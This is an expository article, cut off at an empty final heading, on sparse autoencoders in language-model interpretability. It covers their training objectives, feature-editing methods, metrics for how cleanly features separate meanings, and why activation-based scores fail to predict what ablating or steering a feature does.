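# Feature disentanglement and causal effectiveness in sparse autoencoders

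## Sparse autoencoders and the two things asked of their features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a combination of a few items from a long learned list. Researchers call these items features, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as apostrophes, female names or legal terms. Researchers read features to find out what a model represents and edit them to change what it does. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, disagree about whether the features that are easiest to read are also the best ones to edit.

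### From neurons to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Between two layers, the model's state at each token is a list of numbers called the activation vector. In Pythia-70M, a small open model used in many SAE experiments, this vector has 512 entries. Researchers usually take the vector from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Later layers work from these vectors, so the vectors must encode what the model has computed about the text so far.

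Reading the vector one number, or "neuron", at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can be active on unrelated kinds of text. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition. A vector of $n$ numbers has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but a model may need to represent far more concepts than that. It can still store them as $M \gg n$ slightly overlapping directions, because only a few concepts are present on any one token and they seldom interfere. Each neuron's value then depends on every concept whose direction has a component along that neuron. Superposition remains a hypothesis, but the case for SAEs does not depend on it.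 Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and readable breakdown of the vector would be useful even if the model did part of its computing in some other way.

### The equations

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a much longer vector $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$, and a decoder, which turns that back into an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ of the original:

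$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} f_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j .$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ to zero. Feature $j$ is active, or "fires", when $f_j(\mathbf{x})$ is positive. An active feature adds a multiple of its decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ to the reconstruction. This direction is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, usually scaled to length one, and the full set of directions is called the dictionary. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used 64 features per dimension for Pythia-70M, or 32,768 features for a vector of 512 numbers.

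Training runs the SAE on a large collection of activation vectors and adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})).$$

The left-hand term measures reconstruction error, and the other is a sparsity penalty weighted by $\lambda$. The natural penalty would be the number of active features, whose average over tokens is the SAE's L0, but this count changes in whole-number steps and so provides no useful gradient for ordinary training. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), whose method later work builds on, instead penalised the sum of the activations (the L1 norm). This causes shrinkage, in which the SAE underestimates all activations because making any of them smaller reduces the penalty. With one feature, a true value of 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the loss is $(1-f)^2 +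 f$, which is lowest at $f = 1/2$.

Most later designs change how the encoder selects active features, or what the loss rewards:

- ReLU SAEs, the original kind, set negative values to zero and rely on the L1 penalty for sparsity.
- TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest values on each token and drop the penalty altogether, so the designer sets L0 directly; Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4.
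- BatchTopK SAEs, the proposal of Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply that rule to a whole batch, so that some tokens get more than $k$ features and others fewer; after training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule.
- Gated SAEs use one encoder path to determine which features are active and another to estimate how strongly, and put the L1 penalty on the on-off path alone, which removes most of the shrinkage.
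- JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature and zero everything below it. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, penalised L0 itself, using an estimate of the missing slope.
- Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. In the version of Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the first $m_1$ features must reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$ unaided, then the first $m_2$, and so on, and the loss adds up the misses. This pushes general concepts into the early features.

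For a dictionary of a given size, a lower L0 normally means a worse reconstruction. This well-established trade-off is separate from any trade-off between how clean a feature's meaning is and how strong its effects are. Neither term of the loss measures whether a feature has a recognisable meaning or what the language model goes on to write.

### Ablation, steering and clamping

Every edit to a single feature moves the activation vector along $\mathbf{d}_j$. The edits differ in how far they move it. Suppose $\mathbf{d}_j$ has length one, and compare a token where the feature fires at 3 with a token where it is silent:

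| Edit | New activation vector | Shift where $f_j = 3$ | Shift where $f_j = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $\mathbf{x} - f_j\mathbf{d}_j$ | −3 | 0 |
| Mean ablation, reference mean $r = 0.5$ | $\mathbf{x} + (r - f_j)\,\mathbf{d}_j$ | −2.5 | +0.5 |
| Clamping to $c = 10$ | $\mathbf{x} + (c - f_j)\,\mathbf{d}_j$ | +7 | +10 |
| Steering by adding $\alpha = 10$ | $\mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_j$ | +10 | +10 |

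Clamping holds the feature at a chosen value regardless of the text. Zero ablation is clamping to zero, and clamping to a high value is a form of steering. Unlearning methods often clamp to zero or a negative value. Zero ablation changes nothing where the feature is inactive, so it can only show effects on text that already contains the concept. Steering also works on text unrelated to the concept. Experimenters commonly set $\alpha$ to a multiple of the feature's largest observed activation, because the same $\alpha$ may be very large for one feature and trivial for another.

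All four formulas start from the model's true activation $\mathbf{x}$, not the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. This matters because the reconstruction always leaves some error $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, so that $\mathbf{x} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$. Marks and colleagues reported that this error made up 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations for their Pythia-70M SAEs. Even small errors can make the model's predictions substantially worse. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of the same model with its reconstruction, without editing any features. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

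Now suppose an experimenter sets feature $j$ to zero, decodes, feeds the result to the rest of the model and compares the output with that of the untouched model. The activation has changed by

$$(\hat{\mathbf{x}} - f_j\mathbf{d}_j) - \mathbf{x} = -f_j\mathbf{d}_j - \boldsymbol{\varepsilon},$$

which mixes the removal of the feature with the removal of everything the SAE failed to capture. Adding the error back cures this:

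$$(\hat{\mathbf{x}} - f_j\mathbf{d}_j) + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon} = \mathbf{x} - f_j\mathbf{d}_j .$$

In practice, the experimenter computes $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ once on the unedited input and holds it fixed, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes. The model with the SAE in place then gives exactly its original outputs until someone edits a feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) instead compared the edited reconstruction with the unedited one. Both leave out the error, so it cannot be mistaken for an effect of the feature, but they measured the feature's effect in a model that runs on reconstructions.

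The steering procedure in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) does not correct for the error. It replaces the activation with the decoder's output, so the steered text reflects the missing error as well as the amplified feature. Restoring the error also has a drawback, because if part of a concept lies in $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, ablating every feature for that concept still leaves that part in the model.

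### One meaning, and a matching effect

Researchers want a feature to be disentangled, meaning that it represents one concept, and causally effective, meaning that changing it changes the corresponding behaviour. For example, a feature for female names should activate only on female names such as "Mary" and "Jane". Removing it should make the model less likely to continue with "she", and amplifying it should make "she" more likely. If the edit also makes the model worse at grammar or geography, the feature lacks selectivity.

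*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, combines both demands, saying that a feature plausibly has one meaning when its strongest examples share a concept and when ablating or steering it changes the model's behaviour as expected. It treats ablation as evidence that a feature is necessary for a behaviour on the texts tested, and steering as evidence that it is sufficient in a given context. A feature can easily pass one test and fail the other, for instance when the model has another way to reach the same answer.

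It was reasonable to expect that editing features with clear meanings would change the model's behavior in predictable ways. If the model stores each concept along its own direction, the SAE recovers those directions, and later layers read the concepts from them, then subtracting a direction should remove its concept from every later computation and leave other concepts nearly unchanged. A clear meaning would be a sign that the SAE had found one of the model's own variables. Early results were consistent with this view. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that removing an interpretable feature "should have a logical effect" on the next token. In their example, subtracting a feature that fires on apostrophes mainly lowered the model's score for a following "s", as in "let's".

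The expectation became working practice. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) notes that studies commonly steer with a single feature no matter how many seem relevant, and that this assumes one coordinate is enough both to represent a concept and to control it. But Guo, Li and Chen (2026) point out in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that "discovery is observational, yet use is interventional." A feature's clear meaning shows that its activity correlates with a concept in ordinary text, but not that later layers use the direction $\mathbf{d}_j$, or that they use it for what the label suggests.

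### Concentrated and distributed effects

The apostrophe feature fires on the apostrophe in "let's", but not on all apostrophes. The same SAE has another feature for those in "I'll" and "they'll", and a third for those in "don't" and "won't". Each feature is quite clean, so disentanglement is high. But completeness, the degree to which only one feature captures a concept, is low, so ablating the feature for "let's" would not remove apostrophes in general.

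An effect is concentrated when one or a few features produce most of it, as with the apostrophe feature and the "s" that follows, and distributed when many features each produce a little. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives an example of a distributed effect in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. The model has to finish sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the right answer is "Bob". Removing fifteen name-selective features at once left the model correct on 98% of prompts, although each feature contributed to predicting its own name.

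If several features carry the same concept, ablating one may have little effect because the others still carry it. A weak ablation result therefore has at least two explanations. The model may not use the feature, or it may use it along with many others. For this reason, the analysis of chatbot personas in *Many Are My Names* (2026) relies on steering instead of ablation.

### Three claims behind the word "trade-off"

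A "trade-off" between disentanglement and causal effectiveness can stand for three different claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The mildest claim is that the two properties are only weakly related, so knowing how clean a feature is helps little in predicting what an edit to it will do. To test this, researchers score many features or many SAEs on both properties and compare the rankings. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this for 90 SAEs in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*. They measured interpretability by how well a written description predicts when a feature fires, which is related to disentanglement but not the same thing. The rank correlation with steering success was about 0.30. Ties aside, two randomly chosen SAEs come out in the same order on both measures about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A weak link doesn't imply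 a trade-off, so features that are both clean and effective may well exist, and the practical problem is to find them.

A true trade-off is a stronger claim, that improving one property makes the other worse. A correlation across a mixed collection of SAEs cannot settle this, because the average can combine a positive slope in some designs with a negative one in others. A better test changes one design choice, such as L0 or the training objective, holds the rest fixed and tracks both properties. Early hints conflict. Gao and colleagues found that allowing more active features made the features harder to explain by simple token patterns, while ablating a single feature disturbed fewer of the model's output scores. That looks like a trade-off, though an effect on fewer outputs is closer to selectivity than to strength. The Matryoshka design gave more disentangled features and better targeted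 removal of concepts, though reconstruction was slightly worse. If this holds more widely, the two properties are positively linked.

The word can also describe how side effects grow as a single intervention is made stronger. Arad and colleagues steered a model with a feature for hair. At moderate strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, but at high strength it repeated the word "hair" over and over. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the feature, but it involves no comparison between cleaner and less clean features. Even a perfectly disentangled feature would probably show it, since a large enough push moves the activation vector outside the range that later layers received in training.

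## Measuring how cleanly features separate meanings

To compare how cleanly features separate meanings with how causally effective they are, researchers need to measure the separation. The usual scores combine each feature's activations $f_j(\mathbf{x})$ on a set of texts with either written descriptions of what the texts mean or labels such as "past tense". Some scores fall when one feature responds to several concepts, some when several features represent one concept, and some in either case, so two studies can rate the same SAE differently without either being wrong.

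A dictionary of eight features, tested on a set of sentences, illustrates the differences. Half the sentences are in the past tense, and half, independently of tense, are about the law. Four features cover the past tense: one fires on "was" and "were", one on "had", one on verbs ending in "-ed" and one on irregular verbs such as "went". The other four divide the legal sentences among courts, contracts, statutes and crimes. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each past-tense sentence activates exactly one tense feature, at a value of 1, that each tense feature fires on a quarter of these sentences, and that the legal features behave the same way. Every feature is then perfectly clean, but each concept is distributed across four features.

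### Written descriptions

The automated interpretability score needs no labelled texts. A language model reads the passages on which a feature fires most strongly and writes a short description. A model that has only this description then predicts where the feature fires in new passages. In one version it estimates an activation $\hat{a}_j$ for each token; in another it sorts passages into those that activate the feature and those that do not:

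$$\text{score}_j = \operatorname{corr}\big(\hat{a}_j(\mathbf{x}),\, f_j(\mathbf{x})\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{score}_j = \frac{\text{passages sorted correctly}}{\text{all passages}} .$$

A high score means that a short description is enough to predict the feature's activity. Such a feature usually has one meaning, but a feature for both apostrophes and Korean text could also score well if its description mentioned both. All eight features in the example could score close to 1, because a feature's score doesn't depend on how many others share its concept.

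The descriptions also depend on which passages the model reads. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) examined a GPT-2 feature that Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features, labels "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". The feature fires on 47.5% of all inputs and is about equally active for both senses of 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". The label may fit the feature's strongest activations, but it doesn't describe most of the feature's activity. Scoring would miss this problem if it only compared passages where the feature fires most strongly with passages where it doesn't fire.

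### Probes and correlations

Sparse probing measures how many features it takes to detect a concept. The experimenter picks a set $S$ of $k$ features and trains a simple classifier on them to predict whether the concept $z$ is present:

$$\hat{p}(z = 1 \mid \mathbf{x}) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\Big), \qquad |S| = k .$$

The score is the classifier's accuracy on new text. High accuracy at $k = 1$ means that one feature is nearly enough to detect the concept, and a steady rise with $k$ means that the information is spread across several features. In the example, one tense feature gives 62.5% because it catches a quarter of the past-tense sentences with no false positives. Each further tense feature adds 12.5 points, so four give 100%. Real SAEs can need more. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, probe accuracy generally leveled off at about ten features.

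In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result for word senses using an SAE that breaks down the rows of the model's unembedding matrix instead of its activations. These rows turn the final activation vector into a score for each possible next token. For each sense of an ambiguous word, they chose the eight features whose contributions to the word's score differed most between that sense and the others. They then assigned new sentences to the sense whose eight features contributed most. On 20 ambiguous words in Qwen3.5-2B, an open model from Alibaba, this method chose the right sense 89.9% of the time, averaged over senses. A classifier using all features reached 94.7%, and one using the full activation vector reached 95.8%. Shuffling the training labels reduced the eight-feature accuracy to 40.8%. These results suggest that a few features carry most of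 the information about a word's sense.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) allows only one feature per concept. For each of $n$ concepts, the experimenter finds the feature that correlates most strongly with it on training data, then averages these correlations on test data:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \rho_{\text{test}}\big(f_{i(j)},\, z_j\big), \qquad i(j) = \arg\max_i \big|\rho_{\text{train}}(f_i, z_j)\big| .$$

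An MCC of 1 means that every concept has one feature that tracks it exactly, apart from scale. In the eight-feature example, the correlation between "past tense" and any one of its features is $1/\sqrt{7}$, so the MCC is about 0.38. If the dictionary instead had a single feature that added the two concepts together, its correlation with each would be $1/\sqrt{2}$, for an MCC of 0.71. The entangled feature scores higher than the eight clean ones, so we can't tell from a low MCC which fault an SAE has.

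### Disentanglement and completeness

The DCI framework, short for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, scores the two faults separately. The experimenter trains a classifier to predict each concept from all the features and records how much it relies on each one. Let $R_{ij} \geq 0$ be the importance of feature $i$ for concept $j$, scaled so that the importances for each concept add up to 1. With $N$ features and $K$ concepts,

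$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_{ij} \log_K p_{ij}, \quad p_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k} R_{ik}}, \qquad\qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{ij} \log_N R_{ij} .$$

Both formulas are 1 minus an entropy, which measures how evenly something is spread. Disentanglement $D_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ helps to predict only one concept, and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. Completeness $C_j$ is 1 if only one feature helps to predict concept $j$, and 0 if all features matter equally.

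In the example, each tense feature has an importance of 1/4 for the past tense and 0 for the law. Its row rescales to (1, 0), which has no entropy, so $D_i = 1$. The past tense has four importances of 1/4 and four of 0, which gives

$$C_j = 1 + 4 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4}\log_8 \tfrac{1}{4} = 1 - \log_8 4 = 1 - \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3} .$$

*From Isolation to Entanglement* reports the same pattern in real SAEs, with high disentanglement and low completeness on sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain.

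Completeness depends on the size of the dictionary. A concept spread evenly over $m$ of the $N$ features in a dictionary has a completeness of $1 - \log_N m$. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, the same four tense features would give 0.87, and a completeness of 1/3 would mean an even spread over 1,024 features. Disentanglement drops steeply even for mild mixing. With two concepts, a feature whose importance splits 75 to 25 scores only 0.19. Disentanglement also depends on which concepts the experimenter has labelled. If the labels cover only tense and law, a feature that fires on past-tense verbs and on dinosaurs can still score 1.

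Informativeness is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the whole feature vector. DCI-ES, an extended version of DCI, adds explicitness, which is high when a very simple classifier is enough. An SAE could score 1 on both even if every feature mixed several concepts, because a linear classifier can undo the mixing by combining features, which someone editing a single feature can't do.

### Separating activation strengths

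A feature may fire on several kinds of text but much more strongly on one of them. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, introduced a separability score for this case, as part of a study of concept removal. They sort texts into $k$ classes, such as news topics, and estimate the distribution $q_i$ of a feature's activations on each class $i$. With $m = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i q_i$ for the average distribution and $H$ for entropy in bits, the feature's score is the normalised Jensen-Shannon distance

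$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac{H(m) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(q_i)}{\log_2 k}} .$$

A feature scores 0 if it behaves identically on all classes and 1 if no two classes share any activation values. An SAE's score is the average over its features. On news topics, neurons in Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, averaged 0.37, compared with 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.71 for one with about 65,000. The gain was smaller on texts labelled by emotion, where the neurons averaged 0.32 and the two SAEs scored 0.43 and 0.45, respectively.

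A feature can have high separability and still respond to more than one meaning. One that fired at 1 for sport, 4 for business, 7 for science and 10 for world news would score 1 despite responding to all four topics. A feature that perfectly separated sport from the other three topics but treated those three alike would score only 0.64. Fereidouni and colleagues partly correct for this by assigning 1 to any feature whose activations all belong to a single class. But this rule also assigns 1 to a feature that fires on just one test text. Large, sparse dictionaries contain many rarely active features, so the rule may account for some of their lead over neurons.

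In the same study, Fereidouni and colleagues also made a cruder count that does not depend on this rule. For each part of speech, they listed the 80 units with the highest mean activation. The overlap between the lists fell from about 38% for neurons to 18% for the smaller SAE. SAE features seem cleaner than neurons, though far from perfectly clean.

### Ambiguous words

Words with several senses are a harder test, because the spelling stays the same while the meaning changes. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2025) introduces PS-Eval, a benchmark built from 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a target word. In half the pairs the word has the same sense, as with an open "space" in the jungle and the "space" between someone's teeth. In the other half it has different senses, as when one of those sentences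 is paired with one about astronauts walking in outer "space".

For each sentence, the benchmark records which SAE feature fires most strongly on the target word. Ideally, a pair of sentences shares this top feature exactly when the word has the same sense in both. Recall is the share of same-sense pairs with the same top feature, and specificity is the share of different-sense pairs with different top features. Precision is the share of pairs with the same top feature that also have the same sense, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all pairs whose top features correctly indicate whether the senses match.

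Minegishi and colleagues tested SAEs that other groups had published for three models. The last two rows of the table below show the scores two useless dictionaries would get.

| SAE | Same-sense pairs sharing a top feature | Different-sense pairs sharing a top feature | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 68% | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 70% | 0.52 | 0.60 |
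| Same feature for every sentence | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Features chosen at random | about 0% | about 0% | 0.50 | about 0 |

Even in the GPT-2 SAE, most different-sense pairs share a top feature. In the other two SAEs, the top feature contains almost no information about the sense. Weaker features, which the benchmark ignores, may well contain that information, and Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature does not always reflect the word's meaning. The table also shows a weakness of F1, since a dictionary that always returned the same feature would score higher than two of the three real dictionaries.

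Minegishi and colleagues conclude that a better balance between reconstruction and sparsity does not necessarily bring better sense separation. In the SAEs they trained on GPT-2 small, ReLU had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and TopK, even though JumpReLU and TopK were developed to improve that balance. The result is suggestive at best, because F1 rewards features that ignore the sense and, according to one caption in the paper's appendix, JumpReLU came first. The SAEs were also unusually dense, with an L0 between 190 and 831 for a vector of 768 numbers, whereas the Gemma SAEs that Fereidouni and colleagues used had around 100 active features. The ranking may therefore not hold for SAEs of ordinary sparsity.

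Larger dictionaries did better on accuracy, which is a fairer measure, up to about 64 features per dimension. Beyond that the gains levelled off.

The evidence about layer depth is weaker. Specificity rose from about the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers onward, even as reconstruction got worse, and Minegishi and colleagues infer that deeper layers separate senses better. They draw a similar conclusion about attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, whose outputs gave high specificity but low F1. But specificity also rises when features change from sentence to sentence for any reason, and random features bring it to almost 1, so unstable features would also produce high specificity with low F1.

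Minegishi and colleagues also examined how the top feature might affect the model's output. They multiplied its decoder direction by the unembedding matrix to find which next tokens it directly favours. For "space" in the astronaut sentence, these included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity"; for the gap between teeth, they included "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". The tokens match the meaning less well for "ball" in the sense of a dance, where the list starts with the word fragment "oons". The calculation leaves out everything that later layers do with the feature, and they did not test its effects by editing activations.

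### Word form and meaning

Many features may share a top position across senses because they respond to the word itself. To measure this, Ait Hou and Hwa compared neuron activations for pairs of words in a two-by-two design: same or different word, same or different meaning. They used 407 ambiguous words and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations than different words with the same meaning. They express the gap as a share of the full range of similarity:

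$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\bar{M}_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - \bar{M}_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{\bar{M}_{\text{same word, same meaning}} - \bar{M}_{\text{different word, different meaning}}} .$$

In GPT-2 this ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. A high starting value is expected, because two occurrences of a word enter the model as the same vector, and the input vectors alone give a ratio of 0.71. The last layer is more striking, because word form still outweighs meaning there.

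Some SAE features also fail to distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word. For each such word, Ait Hou and Hwa took the features that fired regularly on it and counted those whose mean activation differed between the two senses by less than half a standard deviation. These "sense-blind" features made up 18 to 36% of the active ones, depending on the model and layer. Making the dictionary four times larger barely changed their share, which averaged 26% with 32,000 features and 28% with 128,000 across five GPT-2 layers. This fits the levelling-off in PS-Eval. It also fits the many shared top features there, if sense-blind features tend to be among the strongest on a word.

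A sense-blind feature can easily get a good activation score. If every test sentence about finance contains "bank" and no other sentence does, a feature for the word "bank" will look like a feature for finance. To tell the two apart, the test set must also include labeled sentences about riverbanks. Ait Hou and Hwa treat sense-blind features in general as encoding word form. This is doubtful for the feature with the misleading Neuronpedia label, because a feature that fires on nearly half of all inputs hardly identifies a word.

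Ait Hou and Hwa also ran an ablation, on neurons in GPT-2's feed-forward blocks rather than SAE features. For 53 ambiguous words, they selected neurons whose activations differed by more than two standard deviations between two senses of the word. They mean-ablated these neurons at the ambiguous word, in all layers at once, and measured how perplexity changed on sentences using each sense.

| Neurons ablated (142 per group) | Change on sense-A sentences | Change on sense-B sentences |
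|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Ablating selective neurons mainly harmed the matching sense, which suggests that neurons that separate meanings more cleanly also have more selective effects. Ait Hou and Hwa report a 6.6-fold advantage over sense-blind neurons, but nearly all of it comes from sense B. For sense A, the change was 0.55, and ablating random neurons produced a change at least as large in the opposite direction. The advantage also seems to shrink in bigger models. Ablating selective neurons changed the output three to five times as much as ablating the comparison groups in models with up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with 12 or 13 billion.

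Ait Hou and Hwa warn that steering with sense-blind SAE features will spread changes across a word's senses. This is a reasonable extrapolation from the neuron result, but it appears to be untested. No published experiment seems to have ablated or steered sense-specific SAE features and measured the effect on a word's other senses. Closely related work by He and colleagues predicts senses from features but does not edit those features to change how the model uses a word.

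### What activation scores leave out

None of the formulas above includes the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ or anything that happens in later layers. Replacing $\mathbf{d}_j$ with an unrelated direction while keeping the encoder fixed would leave every score unchanged, but ablation and steering would then move the activation in a different direction. SAE training rules out such an extreme case because the decoder must reconstruct the activation, but it can still produce a direction that later layers ignore.

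Arad and colleagues sort features by whether they mainly reflect the input or mainly affect the output. Activation scores measure only how features reflect the input.

Separation scores can also understate how much a difference matters. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) followed ambiguous words through three models. The activation vectors for two senses of a word were furthest apart in the middle layers and grew more alike towards the end, where the predictions differed most. Swapping the late-layer vectors between sentences still moved the predictions towards the other sense. The study examined whole activation vectors, not SAE features, but a feature score based on distance or overlap could miss small, influential differences in the same way.

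The scores also contain no information about the side effects of steering. According to *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026), no earlier work had shown how to predict, without intervening, which features would steer a model stably and leave its other behaviour mostly intact.

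## Why activation patterns do not determine what an intervention does

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes a feature as reading from the residual stream through its encoder and writing to it through its decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_j$. It points out that what a feature reads can have a recognisable meaning even if what it writes does not, and vice versa. Interventions act through the decoder direction, but activation scores measure only what the encoder reads.

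Let $F(\mathbf{x})$ be some number at the model's output, such as the log-probability of a particular next word. Its gradient $\nabla F$ lists how much $F$ changes per unit change in each entry of $\mathbf{x}$. For small edits, the change in $F$ is approximately

$$\text{ablation:}\;\; -f_j(\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{d}_j^{\top}\nabla F(\mathbf{x}), \qquad\qquad \text{steering:}\;\; \alpha\;\mathbf{d}_j^{\top}\nabla F(\mathbf{x}) .$$

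The factor $\mathbf{d}_j^{\top}\nabla F$ is the model's sensitivity to the feature's decoder direction. The effect of ablating the feature depends on both the encoder, through $f_j$, and the decoder, while the effect of steering by a fixed amount depends only on the decoder.

### Three features for one concept

Suppose activation vectors have two entries and equal (1, 1) on past-tense sentences and (0, 0) on all others. Later layers use only the first entry, so the model's score for a past-tense verb as the next word is $F = 2x_1$. The table compares three possible features when each is ablated on a past-tense sentence and when each is used for steering, by adding $\mathbf{d}_j$ once to the activation vector of a sentence in another tense.

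| Feature | Activation on past-tense sentences | Decoder direction | Change in $F$ from ablation | Change in $F$ from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | (1, 0) | −2 | +2 |
| Silent | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | +2 |
| Unread | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The silent feature's decoder exactly matches the direction that later layers use, but its encoder threshold, say 1.5, is too high for it ever to fire. Ablation then subtracts zero times $\mathbf{d}_j$ and changes nothing. Steering bypasses the encoder, so it works as well as it does with the working feature. The working and unread features have identical activations, so they get the same value on every activation score, although the unread feature has no effect.

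Liu and Deng found that features active at the same position in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B can differ greatly in their effects when ablated. They paired each feature whose decoder direction favours a coherent group of next tokens with a feature of equal norm that fired at the same position but favoured no such group. Ablating the token-favouring features changed the score of their top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched features. Liu and Deng also identified features that favour no particular token but mainly influence where the next layer's attention goes. Ablating these changed the relevant attention weights at least nine times as much, in the median, as ablating matched features did.

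### What observed activations leave open

Activations alone say nothing about the sensitivity, but a researcher could also record the model's outputs. If the model is more likely to answer "Paris" whenever a feature fires, it seems natural to expect that removing the feature will make "Paris" less likely. Guo and colleagues asked whether records of this kind determine the effect of an intervention. They define the intervention attribution of an edit $\Delta(\mathbf{x})$ as

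$$A(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(\mathbf{x})^{\top}\nabla F(\mathbf{x})\big] .$$

To compute the attribution, one runs the model on each prompt, obtains the gradient with a backward pass (the calculation also used to train neural networks), multiplies the gradient by the edit entry by entry, and adds up the products. One then averages these sums over prompts. Here $\mathbf{x}$ contains the activations at every token position except the first, because an ablation can change several positions at once.

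Guo and colleagues prove that the observed activations and outputs generally do not fix this quantity. The tense example shows why. Consider the family of functions

$$F_t(\mathbf{x}) = 2x_1 + t\,(x_2 - x_1) .$$

For every observed sentence, $x_1 = x_2$, so all these functions give the same outputs. But steering along (0, 1) changes $F_t$ by $t$, which can be any number. Correlations, rank tests, differences between class averages and probe weights are the same for every $t$, so none of them determines even the sign of the effect. The same argument applies whenever the average edit has a component along which the observed activations never vary.

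That condition held in all of Guo and colleagues' experiments. They compared prompts with the same task, answer and length, which gave groups of at most eleven. Eleven activation vectors differ along at most ten directions, out of hundreds or thousands, and the median steering edit had over 99.9% of its length outside those directions. The figure is this high partly because the groups were small, and more prompts would cover more directions. The proof also allows $F$ to be almost any smooth function, whereas a trained model is one particular function whose gradient anyone with the weights can compute. The result therefore limits only what discovery scores can establish without gradients or interventions.

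Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about interpretability research in general in *Position*. They classify both SAE features and automatically written descriptions as evidence of association only. For example, activations at some layer may predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request. But if something represented in an earlier layer influences both the activations and the refusal, editing the activations might not change the refusal rate.

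### Three sources of error

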